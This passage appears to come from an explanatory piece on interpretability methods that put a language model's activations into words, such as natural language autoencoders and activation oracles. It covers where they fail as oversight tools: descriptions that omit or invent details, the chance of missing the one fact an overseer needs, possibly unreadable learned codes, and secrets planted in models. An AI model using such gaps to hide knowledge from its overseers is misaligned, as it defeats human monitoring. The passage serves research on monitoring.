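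The standard prompt, reproduced in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), also limits the description of each vector to two or three snippets of text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that such descriptions can leave out information or add plausible details that the activity doesn't support.

Different methods also produce quite different descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares an autoencoder's description with an activation oracle's answer for the same vector. The two shared only a minority of their concepts, so either each missed much of what the other found, or at least one included things that weren't there.

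The fraction of variance explained does not measure how much knowledge the description contains. If the vector's representation of whether the diamond is safe accounted for 0.1 per cent of the variance, a description could capture the other 99.9 per cent and omit the only fact the overseer wanted. The measure also covers only the model's activity at one point, when much of its knowledge is not in use. Because training rewards reconstruction, the two networks could in principle develop a code that people can't read, much like the number that encodes a whole belief in its digits.

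### The unknown total

None of these experiments on language models measures what share of a model's knowledge it recovered, because nobody knows the total. Researchers who plant a secret in a model know what they planted, but the model also holds everything it learned from its original training. A 90 per cent success rate in finding the secret means that the method worked in nine trials out of ten, not that it recovered 90 per cent of what the model knew.

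Researchers know the total only when they build the whole world that a model learns about. In the 20-state environment, Richens and colleagues could compare every recovered probability with the true one. Shai and colleagues also trained small transformers on data from five hidden processes, which determine exactly what an ideal observer would believe after each token. Researchers could train such a network to answer questions too, then compare its reports with the full belief of 242 numbers. This would measure how much of the belief a reporting method recovers, though a method that worked at this scale might not work on a language model.
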